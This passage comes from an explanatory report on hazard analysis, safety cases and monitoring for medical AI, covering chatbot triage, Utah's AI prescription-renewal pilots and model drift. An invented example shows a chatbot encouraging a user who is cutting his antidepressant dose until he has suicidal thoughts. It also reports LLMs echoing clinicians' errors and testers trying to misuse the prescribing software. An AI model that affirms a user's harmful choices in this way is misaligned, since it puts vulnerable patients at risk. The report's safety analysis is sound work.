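In some conversations about suicide, ChatGPT Health displays a banner that offers help and links to 988, the American crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a vignette about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only the history, but in none when it also included normal blood results, which had no bearing on the danger.

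The researchers then added five scenarios about suicidal thoughts, for a total of 14. Only four of the 14 ever triggered the banner, and the other ten did not trigger it in any of 160 responses. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, although having a method in mind usually signals greater danger.

Responses without the banner sometimes still gave reasonable advice. In both versions of the 27-year-old's case, every response recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the doctors had accepted as one of two reasonable answers. But someone in crisis at two in the morning may need to talk to a person at once, and the banner offers a way to do that. Showing the banner inconsistently is also a hazard, because a person who doesn't see it may assume their situation is not so serious.

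Harm can also build up over a long series of messages. In an invented example, a man who feels tired asks whether his antidepressant could be the cause. The chatbot correctly says it could and suggests talking to his doctor. A week later he asks how people usually cut down. He then reports that he has halved the dose and feels better, and the chatbot encourages him. By the fifth week he is sleeping badly and sees no point in going on, but by then the chatbot is treating stopping the drug as a success.

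Each reply might look acceptable on its own, so a reviewer who scored them one by one could pass them all. A doctor who saw the man at the start and again in the fifth week would be more likely to notice the change. The user's own views may also steer the model. In experiments by Lopez and colleagues, LLMs often repeated a clinician's mistakes after seeing them, and a patient who returns every night gives the model far more opinion than a single list of diagnoses does.

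Neither triage study can show how often this happens, because Ramaswamy and colleagues started a new conversation for every response, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues scored replies to single messages.

### Allegations, findings and rankings

A family that blames a chatbot for a death, in a lawsuit or a newspaper, is making an allegation. The allegation becomes a finding if a court, a coroner or a clinical investigation examines the conversation alongside the person's illness, treatment and circumstances and concludes that the chatbot contributed. A settlement usually leaves open whether the chatbot contributed.

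A team can add an alleged sequence of events to the hazard log straight away if it is credible, because a threat model deals with what could happen. But the team shouldn't use it to estimate likelihood, because among millions of users, some will die by suicide after talking to a chatbot even if the chatbot had no effect. A lack of findings is also weak evidence of safety, since the person's relatives may not know that the conversation exists.

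ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* ranks the misuse of AI chatbots first, ahead of being unprepared for a "digital darkness" event. ECRI is an independent American non-profit that works on healthcare safety. It chooses its topics using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device testing, as it explains in *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026*.

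The ranking is a judgement about where hospitals and manufacturers should act, so first place doesn't mean that chatbots injured more patients than any other hazard listed. The ranking also covers use by health professionals. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI tested general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and deliberately left out products designed for health, including ChatGPT Health. ECRI's concern is therefore with tools that people use for medical advice but that weren't built for it.

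### Software that renews prescriptions

A chatbot's advice can harm a patient only if the patient acts on it, but some AI systems can act themselves. In a Utah state pilot that began around the start of 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient proves their identity and answers questions about their health, and the software checks their prescription history. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

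The list of about 190 drugs also leaves out injections and short courses of antibiotics. In the first phase, a doctor has to approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, a requirement that later phases would relax. Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes live review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a threshold of 250 prescriptions for each class of drug. If the limit is 250 patients in total, live review would cover only one or two cases of each drug on average. In July, Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In October, doctors were still approving each one, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia,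 de hol az orvos?* (2026).

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months as percentages. The table converts them to numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, because the doctor wanted more information |
| Refer to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, because the software was too cautious |

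The 65 cases matter most because they would go straight to the pharmacy if no doctor had to approve them. Most of those patients would probably not be harmed, since the blood tests doctors ask for often come back normal. About three months into the pilot, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements as minor to moderate risk.

But the agreement rate may overstate how well the system performs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and that the sample was small. The reviewers also judged each renewal from information the software had gathered, so they might not notice a question it had failed to ask. The state has begun an independent review.

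The software's main weakness is that it lacks the patient's full medical record and relies on the patient's answers and a history of which drugs pharmacies have supplied. If a hospital stops a blood pressure tablet after a fall, the old prescription can still look active, and a patient who misunderstood the change may ask for more. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that this kind of information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It also points out that other services manage without the full record. For example, Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own files, though they can also talk to the patient and may remember them.

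The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or have a free video or phone appointment. One of its reasons was that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. That reason seems to conflict with the rest of the memo, which proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring up-to-date blood results for several other drugs still on the list, including apixaban. The memo also proposes asking patients who take blood thinners about bleeding and painkillers before each renewal. Asking could reveal the risk to the woman with the sore knee, if she remembers the ibuprofen. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

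Outside testers who tried to misuse the software found potential weaknesses. The Office concluded that the safeguards greatly reduce the chance of harm to typical users, and that hard limits prevent the software from supplying controlled drugs. This is more reassuring about accidents than about attacks, because someone who sets out to deceive the software is not a typical user.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the agreement only after it was made, asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The state replied that a doctor reviews every recommendation. This is a fair answer for the first phase, but the state will need a different justification for the later phases, once the reviews stop.

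A newer Utah pilot goes further, because the software chooses the drug. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes from eight topical acne treatments. HealthDay reports that a doctor will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' within about a week after, and will then spot-check at least 10% once a month. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were wrong, a 10% check would find one error on average, and none about a third of the time. By then the patients would already have the drugs. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and dryness, but it would be much harder to defend for blood thinners.

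### What would the person have done otherwise?

The same chatbot can make some patients safer and others less safe, depending on what they would have done without it. As an invented example, suppose it sends 80 of every 100 people with an emergency to hospital. If they would otherwise have phoned a nurse who sends 95, then 15 fewer people get urgent care. If they would otherwise have waited at home, and only 40 would have gone to hospital, then 40 more get it. A threat model that counts only the 20 missed emergencies would not distinguish the two groups.

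Without the system, many people would probably get no advice, or get it too late. The Utah memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no regular primary care provider, and notes that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. A person who runs out of blood pressure tablets in the meantime may stop taking them. The memo also cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, though prescription renewals could prevent only some of these because people miss doses for many other reasons.

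There is little evidence so far that patients benefit, though it is reasonable to expect that they will. About three months into the pilot, the Office had no robust evidence, only anecdotes about benefits such as round-the-clock availability and support in several languages. In the Oxford study, people with an LLM did no better than people with a search engine. But everyone in the study had a search engine or something like it, so it provides little evidence about whether an LLM would help people who can't find or understand health information online.

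Other automated tools make mistakes too. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the NHS 111 online symptom checker. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies but were too cautious about a kidney infection. The NHS checker missed a sudden, sight-threatening rise in eye pressure and recommended a call with a nurse, who might well have caught the problem. Five emergencies are too few to rank the tools.

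The balance of benefit and risk is probably better for simpler tasks. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists several low-stakes uses where chatbots can help, such as explaining medical jargon or preparing questions for an appointment. A patient preparing questions will also see a doctor soon, which restores many of the checks that are missing when someone relies on a chatbot alone.

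### Clinician-facing and patient-facing systems compared

| | Clinician-facing | Patient-facing |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input? | Clinicians, test results and the medical record | The patient, who may not know what matters; sometimes uploaded records or a pharmacy history |
| Who can catch an error? | The clinician, if they have the knowledge and time and don't rely on the AI too much; then nurses, pharmacists and the patient | The patient or a relative; a pharmacist if there is a prescription; a doctor only if the service provides one |
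| What would the user otherwise have done? | Decided without the AI, or asked a colleague | Phoned a nurse, searched online, waited for an appointment or done nothing |
| What is the worst credible harm? | Death after a clinician follows dangerous advice or misses an omission | Death at home from an emergency or suicide, before any professional knows that the person is at risk |
| What can be measured? | The advice, the clinician's decision and often the outcome | The conversation, but rarely what the person did next; for renewals, how often doctors disagree and whether patients keep taking the drug |
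| Which controls are available? | Independent review, checks against the record, training, and the authority to override | Questions about danger signs, reliable crisis messages, quick access to a person, follow-up messages, and limits on what the software may do |
| Who could benefit most? | Patients whose clinician would have missed something | People who would otherwise get no advice or run out of medicine |

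## How does the analysis lead to safeguards?

Once a team has listed the ways a system could harm patients, it turns each hazard into a requirement for what the software or the people around it must do. The team then chooses controls to meet the requirement and gathers evidence that they work.

### From hazard to requirement

The sepsis model described earlier, which recommends doses of vasopressors, shows the whole sequence for one hazard. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) started from a published model that learned from past patients' records to choose among five dose levels. The hazard was a sudden change from one dose to the next. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, wears off within minutes, so a sharp drop can make blood pressure collapse. A sharp rise can cause a stroke or an irregular heartbeat.

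The team found 19 possible causes. Some were unrelated to the model, such as a kinked line or a nurse's mistake in calculating the dose. Five concerned how developers had built the model, and the team wrote a requirement for each. For example, the model might lack the information it needed to avoid sudden changes in the recommended dose, so one requirement was that its inputs be sufficient to control them. The overall requirement was that such changes should be close to clinicians' practice.

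The researchers tested this on the records of 2,160 patients kept out of the training data. They counted the patients with at least one jump of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A jump that large takes a patient from no vasopressor to the highest level, or back, in one step.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with at least one large jump |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
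| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

The original model clearly failed the requirement. The researchers therefore gave it a new input, the change from the previous dose, and added a penalty to the function it minimises during training:

penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

A change of up to 0.75 has no penalty. Above that, the penalty grows with the size of the change, and λ sets its weight.

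Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met, but 8% is still almost three times the clinicians' rate. The word "close" is open to interpretation, so a team should agree on a number before it runs the test. The threshold also misses some large jumps. The five levels stand for doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, but neither the penalty nor the test counts a jump from the second-lowest to the highest, a change of 0.746. Because the test used past records, it can't show whether patients would be safer with the modified model.

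### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. It also shows where each control acts, with preventive controls between the causes and the event, and recovery controls between the event and its consequences.

The table below presents a bow-tie diagram in words for software that looks for cancer on slides of prostate tissue. It combines causes and controls from *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) with some invented details.

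| Causes | Preventive controls | Event | Recovery controls | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scan is out of focus | The software rejects blurred scans | The software finds nothing suspicious on a slide that contains cancer | The pathologist examines the slide before looking at the software's result | The pathologist reports no cancer |
| The model misses a small or unusual tumour | The developer and the hospital test the model on such tumours | | Other slides from the same patient show the cancer, or an extra stain reveals it | The hospital discharges the patient |
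| The result belongs to another patient's slide | A unique link ties each result to one patient | | A suspicious MRI scan leads to another biopsy | Treatment starts too late |

Each preventive control deals with the cause in its row, while the recovery controls can help whatever the cause. If nearly all the controls are of one kind, the team should look for more of the other.

The system in that study, made by the American company Paige, circles the spot most likely to be cancer. In earlier research, the software correctly flagged a slide as cancerous but circled benign tissue, and a pathologist who had correctly diagnosed cancer changed the answer to benign. A later version adds a map that highlights all the suspicious tissue. The map is a recovery control because it gives the pathologist another chance to see the tumour but doesn't make the circle more accurate. In one case from the UK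 hospitals, the circle again fell on benign tissue, but the map highlighted the 0.6 mm tumour.

### Which controls should come first?

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers should first try to design the hazard out. If they can't, they should add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings, instructions and training. Warnings come last because, unlike removing the hazard, they work only if someone reads them, remembers them and acts on them.

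The table sorts common AI safeguards into this order. The examples are invented.

| Safeguard | Place in the order | Example | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower use | Design | The software accepts only prostate biopsies with one standard stain | Staff mislabel a different kind of sample |
| Limits on what the system may do | Design | The software can draft a prescription but can't send it | An update gives it permission to send |
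| Abstention on unfamiliar inputs | Protective measure | The software gives no result for a blurred slide | The pathologist takes the missing result as a negative one |
| Second independent check | Protective measure | Another company's model reviews the advice | Both models make the same mistake |
| Forced verification of high-risk items | Protective measure | The doctor has to type in the dose of a blood thinner before signing | The doctor copies the dose from the draft |
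| Disclaimer | Warning | "AI can make mistakes" appears below every answer | Users stop reading it |

The same safeguard can rank higher or lower depending on how the hospital implements it. Restricting the software to adults is a design control if the software rejects children's scans, but only an instruction if the manual says the software is for adults.

Errors are hard to design out of a deep learning model, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. For four of the eight hazards they identified for the Paige system, the only controls listed are the developer's testing and tuning, training for pathologists, and instructions that the pathologist should make the final decision. Testing and tuning can make errors rarer before release. But when the software does make one of these errors in the hospital, the only listed controls left to protect the patient are training and instructions, which rank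 lowest in the order of controls.

### Do the safeguards work?

Many safeguards have little evidence to support them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that reviews generally present ways to reduce bias as recommendations or design principles, without combining evidence on whether they work. Some individual experiments have tested such methods, including one on interface steps that make people think before they accept AI advice.

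There is more evidence on having several models work together. Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements on NOHARM, their benchmark of potentially harmful medical advice: a model reviewed its own answer, one model revised another's, or one model merged answers that others had produced independently. Combining models did not always help, and a badly chosen combination could make the advice worse. With the same final reviewer and the same number of models, reviewing a different model's answer scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review on a scale that weights errors by severity, but the choice of final reviewer made a bigger difference.

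An earlier version of the study reported a larger gain on a different safety score. The five best combinations of three models scored 8.0 percentage points higher than the five best single models. This comparison favours the combinations, because the researchers tried 31 single models but well over 100 combinations, and the top five from a larger group tend to score higher by chance. A hospital cannot work out from either result how many patients a second model would protect.

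Another safeguard is to withhold AI advice that is probably wrong. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reports simulations in which this helped when the human was more accurate than the model, but showing all of the predictions was better when the model was more accurate.

Suppose, for example, that the auditor withholds 20 predictions, 12 right and eight wrong, and that the doctor would have followed them all. A doctor who gets 15 of those cases right alone makes three more correct decisions than with the predictions, while one who gets only ten right makes two fewer. A hospital therefore needs to know how its clinicians perform without the AI on the cases where the auditor would withhold predictions.

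A third option is retrieval, in which the software searches a chosen collection, such as clinical guidelines, and bases its answer on what it finds. The clinical tools that did best in Wu and colleagues' current results work this way, and they handled changes to minor details of a case better than general models did. But companies also tailor these tools to medical questions in other ways, so the advantage may not come from retrieval alone. In the study's earlier version, one retrieval tool was statistically level with four general models, and the best of the five still made a severe error in about 9% of cases.

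Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of cancer information chatbots in which curated sources reduced hallucinations, but with trade-offs in other qualities of the replies. The curated sources also need protection from the attacks described earlier.

### When controls fail together

An ordinary fault can defeat several controls at once, just as an attacker can. In this invented example, a pathologist, an AI system and a second AI model all check the same slides for cancer, and each misses 10% of the cancers. If their misses were independent, all three would miss one cancer in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

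Now suppose that 100 of every 1,000 slides with cancer have faint staining. Each check misses 55% of the cancers on faint slides and 5% on clear ones, so it still misses 10% overall.

| Invented figures | Faint slides | Clear slides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides with cancer | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Missed by each check alone | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Missed by all three | 16.6 | 0.1 | About 17 |

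Multiplying the average error rates predicted one missed cancer, but the laboratory misses about 17. A fourth check with the same weakness would still leave about nine missed. If the laboratory instead restained every faint slide, and the three checks then did as well on those slides as on the clear ones, together they would miss about one cancer in 8,000. Before adding another control, a team should therefore ask what could make its existing ones fail.

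The sepsis team argued that its six barriers against sudden dose changes were diverse and effective. The infusion pump's alarm is separate from the model, but the evidence for four of the barriers (the choice of patients, the model's design, its evaluation and its interpretability) comes from one database of patient records. If the hospital's patients differ from those in the database, all four could be weaker than they appear.

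The controls for the misplaced circle in Paige's software also share a weakness. The training, the instructions and the map of suspicious tissue all depend on the pathologist having enough time and attention to use them, so all three could fail at once when the pathologist is rushed.

### The safety case for Paige's software

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Jia and colleagues developed one for Paige's software as part of a research project in three NHS trusts. One part flags slides that may contain cancer, and another grades how aggressive the cancer looks. Both parts already had the UK mark for medical devices, and the detection part also had US approval.

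The team began by mapping the clinical workflow. The laboratory scans the slides, the software analyses the images, and the pathologist makes the diagnosis. To encourage pathologists to judge the slide for themselves, the software hides its result until they choose to click a button. But they can click straight away, so this is a weaker safeguard than the one in the sepsis workflow, where doctors give their own recommended dose before they see the model's.

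A second map showed how data moved between computer systems at one hospital. The hospital didn't want the software to have access to patients' identities, so it had to remove them from each image and match each result to the right patient afterwards.

The team then applied SHARD's guide words to both maps. They identified eight hazards from the clinical map: a missed cancer, a false alarm, a delayed result, and five in which the software flags the right slide but gets something else wrong, such as the grade. They used the technical map to find causes, including a mismatch between slides and patients. If two patients' results were swapped, one patient's cancer could go unreported while a healthy patient appeared to have it.

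The team rated four hazards as moderate risks and four as minor, and judged all eight acceptable. Some of the ratings are hard to defend. For example, the team gave a missed cancer a low probability and the highest severity, which covers death and permanent harm. The team's grid classes that combination as a moderate risk, which the team defines as one where "non-serious injury" is possible.

The argument is structured as a tree. The top claim is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of using the software. It depends on four others, about missed cancers, false alarms, partly wrong results and delays. The claim about missed cancers depends on two more: that testing, instructions, training and an extra stain control the model's errors, and that a unique link for each patient prevents mismatches.

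Each claim at the bottom of the diagram should have evidence attached, such as test results. In the published version, all five are still marked "to be developed" because the evidence was due to come from the wider evaluation and the local clinical safety teams. The diagram therefore shows what the hospital would have to demonstrate, but not the evidence for it. The researchers also lacked the data to calculate how often each hazard occurred or to evaluate fully how well pathologists caught the software's errors.

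The manufacturer's approval gave the hospital some confidence in the product, but the hospital had to establish other things for itself:

- **Results reach the right patient.** The hospital's IT specialists built a tool that creates the unique links. The team did not think this made the software safer than in the developer's own analysis, because removing patients' identities had added a risk of its own.
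- **The connections work.** The three trusts connected the software in three different ways. One exported images every day and uploaded them to the cloud. If pathologists have to look up results in a separate system, they have more chances to confuse patients.
- **The parts work together.** Using detection and grading together meant that pathologists could receive a grade they disagreed with. In one case, the software gave a cancer a score of 8 on the Gleason scale, where higher scores mean more aggressive cancer, and the pathologist gave it 7.
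- **The software suits the department.** It had to pass internal validation, then get approval from the department and the trust.
- **Pathologists know its weaknesses.** For example, the software can miscalculate the length of a tumour when tissue samples lie close together on a slide.

### Do safety cases just confirm a decision?

A team that sets out to show a system is safe may stop looking once it has supporting evidence. The temptation is greater if the hospital has already bought the system. This problem has had fatal results in aviation. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and missed serious dangers.

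The Paige case is open to a similar objection. Two of its seven authors worked for the company, and the team rated the hazards itself. The team decided that the worst credible outcome of the misplaced circle was that the pathologist would still find the cancer, because that had happened in the hospitals so far. Yet a pathologist in the earlier research had changed a correct diagnosis. The new map makes this less likely, but a limited period of use can't show that it will never happen again.

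One remedy is independent review by someone who did not work on the case, has nothing to gain from the launch and has the authority to stop it. A reviewer of the Paige case could ask for slides on which the software had missed cancer, and test how many of those cancers pathologists find. But even an independent reviewer may miss the same things the team missed if they read only the documents the team has chosen.

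Before the hospital approves the system, the team can also write down what would defeat each claim. Jia and colleagues do this for the misplaced circle, saying they would have to raise its severity if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide carefully. The table gives invented examples for the same software.

| Claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Each result reaches the right patient | One result under the wrong patient's name in a trial run of 5,000 slides |
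| Pathologists find cancers that the software misses | They find fewer than 90% in a test with planted errors |
| Training prepares pathologists for the software's known errors | Temporary staff use the software without the training |

The hospital has to be able to detect these conditions. "The software causes a patient's death" would be a poor choice, because the death would come years after the missed cancer and few people would connect the two. Even if a trial run found no mismatches in 5,000 slides, the true rate could still be as high as six in 10,000, and the hospital would have to decide whether that was low enough.

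## How does the analysis decide what to monitor?

Writing down what would defeat a safety claim helps only if someone keeps looking for it after launch. For each important hazard in the log, the team chooses an observable sign that the hazard is becoming more likely, a threshold for that sign, an owner who checks it, and an action to take when the sign crosses the threshold.

The team should set the threshold before launch, and can often take it from the hazard log. In entry H-014, the benefit of the added software check disappears if clinicians' own catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, so the threshold should be 60%. A team that sees the results before choosing a number may persuade itself that 55% is acceptable, especially once the clinics depend on the scribe.

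The owner also needs the authority to act. If only the finance director can suspend the software, a pharmacist who spots a problem on a Saturday can't do much about it.

### Five hazards and their warning signs

Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest indicators, owners, review intervals, triggers and responses for each stage of their pathway from failure to harm. They give no numerical thresholds, because acceptable rates depend on the use, the baseline risk, the staffing and the alternatives. The table below applies their scheme to invented systems from earlier sections, and its numbers are invented too.

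| Stage and hazard | Indicator | Review interval | Trigger | Owner and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upstream: the laboratory renames a blood test, and the sepsis model stops receiving it | Share of patients with no result for that test | Before launch, weekly, and after any change to the laboratory's system | More than 10%, when 4% is normal | The data manager suspends the alerts, restores the link and retests the model |
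| 2. AI behaviour: the scribe writes the wrong drug | Wrong drugs per 100 drafts, with separate figures for each clinic | During a silent trial, monthly, and after every update | More than 1.5 | The scribe's manager returns to the previous version |
| 3. People and workflow: clinicians sign notes without reading them properly | Share of planted errors they catch, using errors the software doesn't highlight | In the first month, then quarterly | 34 or fewer out of 50 | The lead clinician withdraws the scribe from the worst clinics and redesigns the review |
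| 4. System effect: the skin tool sends more urgent referrals than the clinic can see | Urgent referrals per week and the longest wait | Weekly | More than 50 referrals for two weeks running | The service manager adds clinics or changes the tool's threshold |
| 5. Harm: a patient takes the wrong drug because of a draft note | Injuries and near misses per 10,000 notes | Immediately for serious events, monthly for totals | Any serious injury, or the same near miss twice in a month | The patient safety lead stops the affected use, corrects the records and investigates |

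The signs near the top give earlier warning but weaker evidence of danger. A missing blood test, for example, might harm nobody. An injury is much stronger evidence, but it comes too late to protect that patient. Nobody yet knows whether hospitals that use this scheme have fewer injuries.

### Why accuracy is a weak monitor

A hospital can monitor a model by checking how many of its predictions came true, but it often learns the outcomes late. If software misses a cancer on a prostate slide, the hospital may not find out for years.

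Some outcomes never reach a hospital's records. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that are checked monthly. One predicts which patients will be readmitted, and its monthly check may undercount readmissions because some patients go to a different hospital.

Treatment can also change the outcome. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop organ failure without prompt treatment. If staff prevent half of these cases, the records show 15 correct alerts and 85 that look false. If staff later tire of the alerts and stop responding, all 30 patients develop organ failure. The alert's positive predictive value then appears to double from 15% to 30% because care has got worse.

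Accuracy also doesn't measure the work a system creates. The skin tool made no mistakes, but its referrals added 30 people to the queue every week.

### Drift in a model for veterans

Even when the outcomes are known, overall accuracy can hide drift, a change in a model's performance over time. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses to estimate a patient's risk of dying or being admitted to hospital within 90 days. Several VA programmes treat the top tenth of scores as high risk. The researchers applied the model, trained on 2016 data, to the records of more than five million veterans a year.

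| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients who died or entered hospital within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Flagged patients who did so (positive predictive value) | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Accuracy stayed the same because the model correctly flagged fewer patients who became seriously ill but correctly passed over more who didn't. Accuracy is a poor measure here anyway, since a model that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate in 2020. The change was noticeable for staff who use the list, because a nurse who phoned everyone on it would have called about seven people for each one who went on to die or enter hospital, up from between five and six. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the higher false positive rate led to 18,288 more false positives.

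Most of the fall in positive predictive value happened because fewer patients became seriously ill. The model always flags a tenth of the patients, so when fewer become seriously ill, more of the flags are wrong. If its sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their 2016 levels, the lower rate of illness alone would have cut the positive predictive value to about 14.9%. The model was therefore only slightly worse at distinguishing patients who would become seriously ill from those who would not, but its list of flagged patients was still less useful.

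The positive predictive value also fell suddenly. It held steady for scores from 2016 to 2018, then dropped to 15.7% for those from 2019, so an occasional review could easily have come too late. Kolla and colleagues link the drift to changes around the COVID-19 pandemic, including in hospital admissions, telehealth and laboratory testing.

The false positives also affected a quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. Among those who had a visit, the proportion of false positives rose from 61.2% in 2018 to 69.1% in 2020. Some of these may not have been mistakes, because good palliative care may keep a person out of hospital.

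### When updating helps

A hospital can respond to drift by recalibrating the model, which adjusts its scores, or by retraining it on newer data. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. Recalibration may do little for a list like the VA's, because it usually leaves patients in the same order, so the same people stay in the top tenth.

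Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, used the records of 141,696 patients at the University of Kansas Medical Center to test retraining. They built a model on data from 2010 and 2011 to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and tested it on patients from 2012 to 2017. Over the whole period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 16.9% to 12.8%.

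Refitting the model on each later year's data improved performance in nearly all cases, and the benefit tended to grow as the original data aged. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who develops the condition above one who doesn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest gain was 0.051, so the old model still ranked patients nearly as well as a refitted one. Combining models based on old and new data worked better than refitting alone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite a 2025 study of kidney injury in which drift varied and updating could improve performance.

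But an update can make a model worse. HCN's *Unraveling the Unpredictable*, a summary of a simulation study, reports that retraining models or introducing new ones could reduce specificity by 8% to 39%. One possible cause is that treatment changes patients' outcomes. If alerts have led staff to rescue patients with very low blood pressure, the new data show those patients doing well, and a retrained model may learn that they are at low risk. The hospital should therefore test an updated model as carefully as it tested the original.

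### Silent trials, staged rollout and rollback

In a silent trial, the software runs on real patients' data but staff don't see its output. The hospital can count how many alerts each ward would get, find out which data are missing, and compare the predictions with what happens to patients. This is the best time to measure accuracy, because nobody acts on the alerts and so they can't change the outcomes. An AI scribe can be tested similarly if clinicians write their own notes while it drafts others for reviewers to check.

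In a silent trial, staff don't see the software's output, so the trial can't show whether they would follow bad advice or tire of the alerts. The team also needs to decide beforehand what to do if the software appears to spot an emergency. If someone acts on an alert, the trial is no longer silent, but ignoring a clear warning would be hard to justify.

The next step is a staged rollout, in which the hospital starts in one or two clinics and expands only if the indicators stay within their limits. Suppose a fault in the scribe harms one patient per 2,000 notes. Launching across all 10,000 monthly notes would harm about five people in the first month, while launching in a clinic that writes 1,000 notes a month would harm an average of 0.5 people.

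However, the small clinic has only about a 40% chance of seeing even one injury that month, so the team shouldn't expand just because nobody has been hurt. It should also check earlier signs, such as the number of wrong drugs in the drafts. If the hospital randomizes the order in which clinics get the scribe, it can compare clinics that have it with those still waiting, which helps separate the scribe's effects from other changes.

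Rollback means returning to an earlier version, or to working without the software. It matters because AI products change after hospitals buy them. In one analysis that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. The hospital should find out before launch whether the vendor can restore an old version, who can order this at night, and how staff will work in the meantime.

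Rolling back a faulty version doesn't correct the notes it has already drafted. If every note records which version drafted it, the hospital can at least find the affected ones and correct them, along with any letters that copied the error.

### How many notes should an audit cover?

Suppose auditors compare 300 signed notes with the recordings and find no wrong drugs. The true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate the chance of finding no errors in 300 notes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* notes with no errors.

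The same reasoning gives the number of notes needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, where *p* is the true error rate:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| True rate | Notes needed | Staff time at five minutes a note |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 50 hours |
| 0.2% (signed notes with a wrong drug in the first scribe example) | 1,497 | 125 hours |
| 0.01% (patients harmed in that example) | 29,956 | About 2,500 hours |

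Random audits therefore work reasonably well for finding common errors but very poorly for finding rare injuries. The figures also depend on auditors noticing every error. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean notes are consistent with a true error rate of 2%.

The team can find more errors by looking where they are most likely. In an earlier example, clinicians caught 90% of the wrong drugs during the day but only 40% in late clinics. On those figures, 500 notes from late clinics would contain three wrong drugs on average, the same number as 1,500 notes chosen at random. But the team can't use the error rate from late clinics as an estimate for the whole hospital.

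Detecting a change in the error rate takes more data than finding a single error. Leaving aside the software check, if the clinicians' catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, the share of signed notes with a wrong drug would rise from 0.2% to 0.4%. The hospital would need to audit about 7,000 notes for a 90% chance of noticing that increase.

It could get the same result by testing clinicians with 50 planted errors in simulated notes and acting if they caught 34 or fewer. This would detect a fall in the catch rate to 60% about nine times in ten and raise a false alarm only about 3% of the time. Measuring the control directly takes much less work than waiting for its failures to show up in the notes. But the planted errors must resemble real ones, and clinicians may read more carefully if they know they are being tested.

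### What incident reports can add

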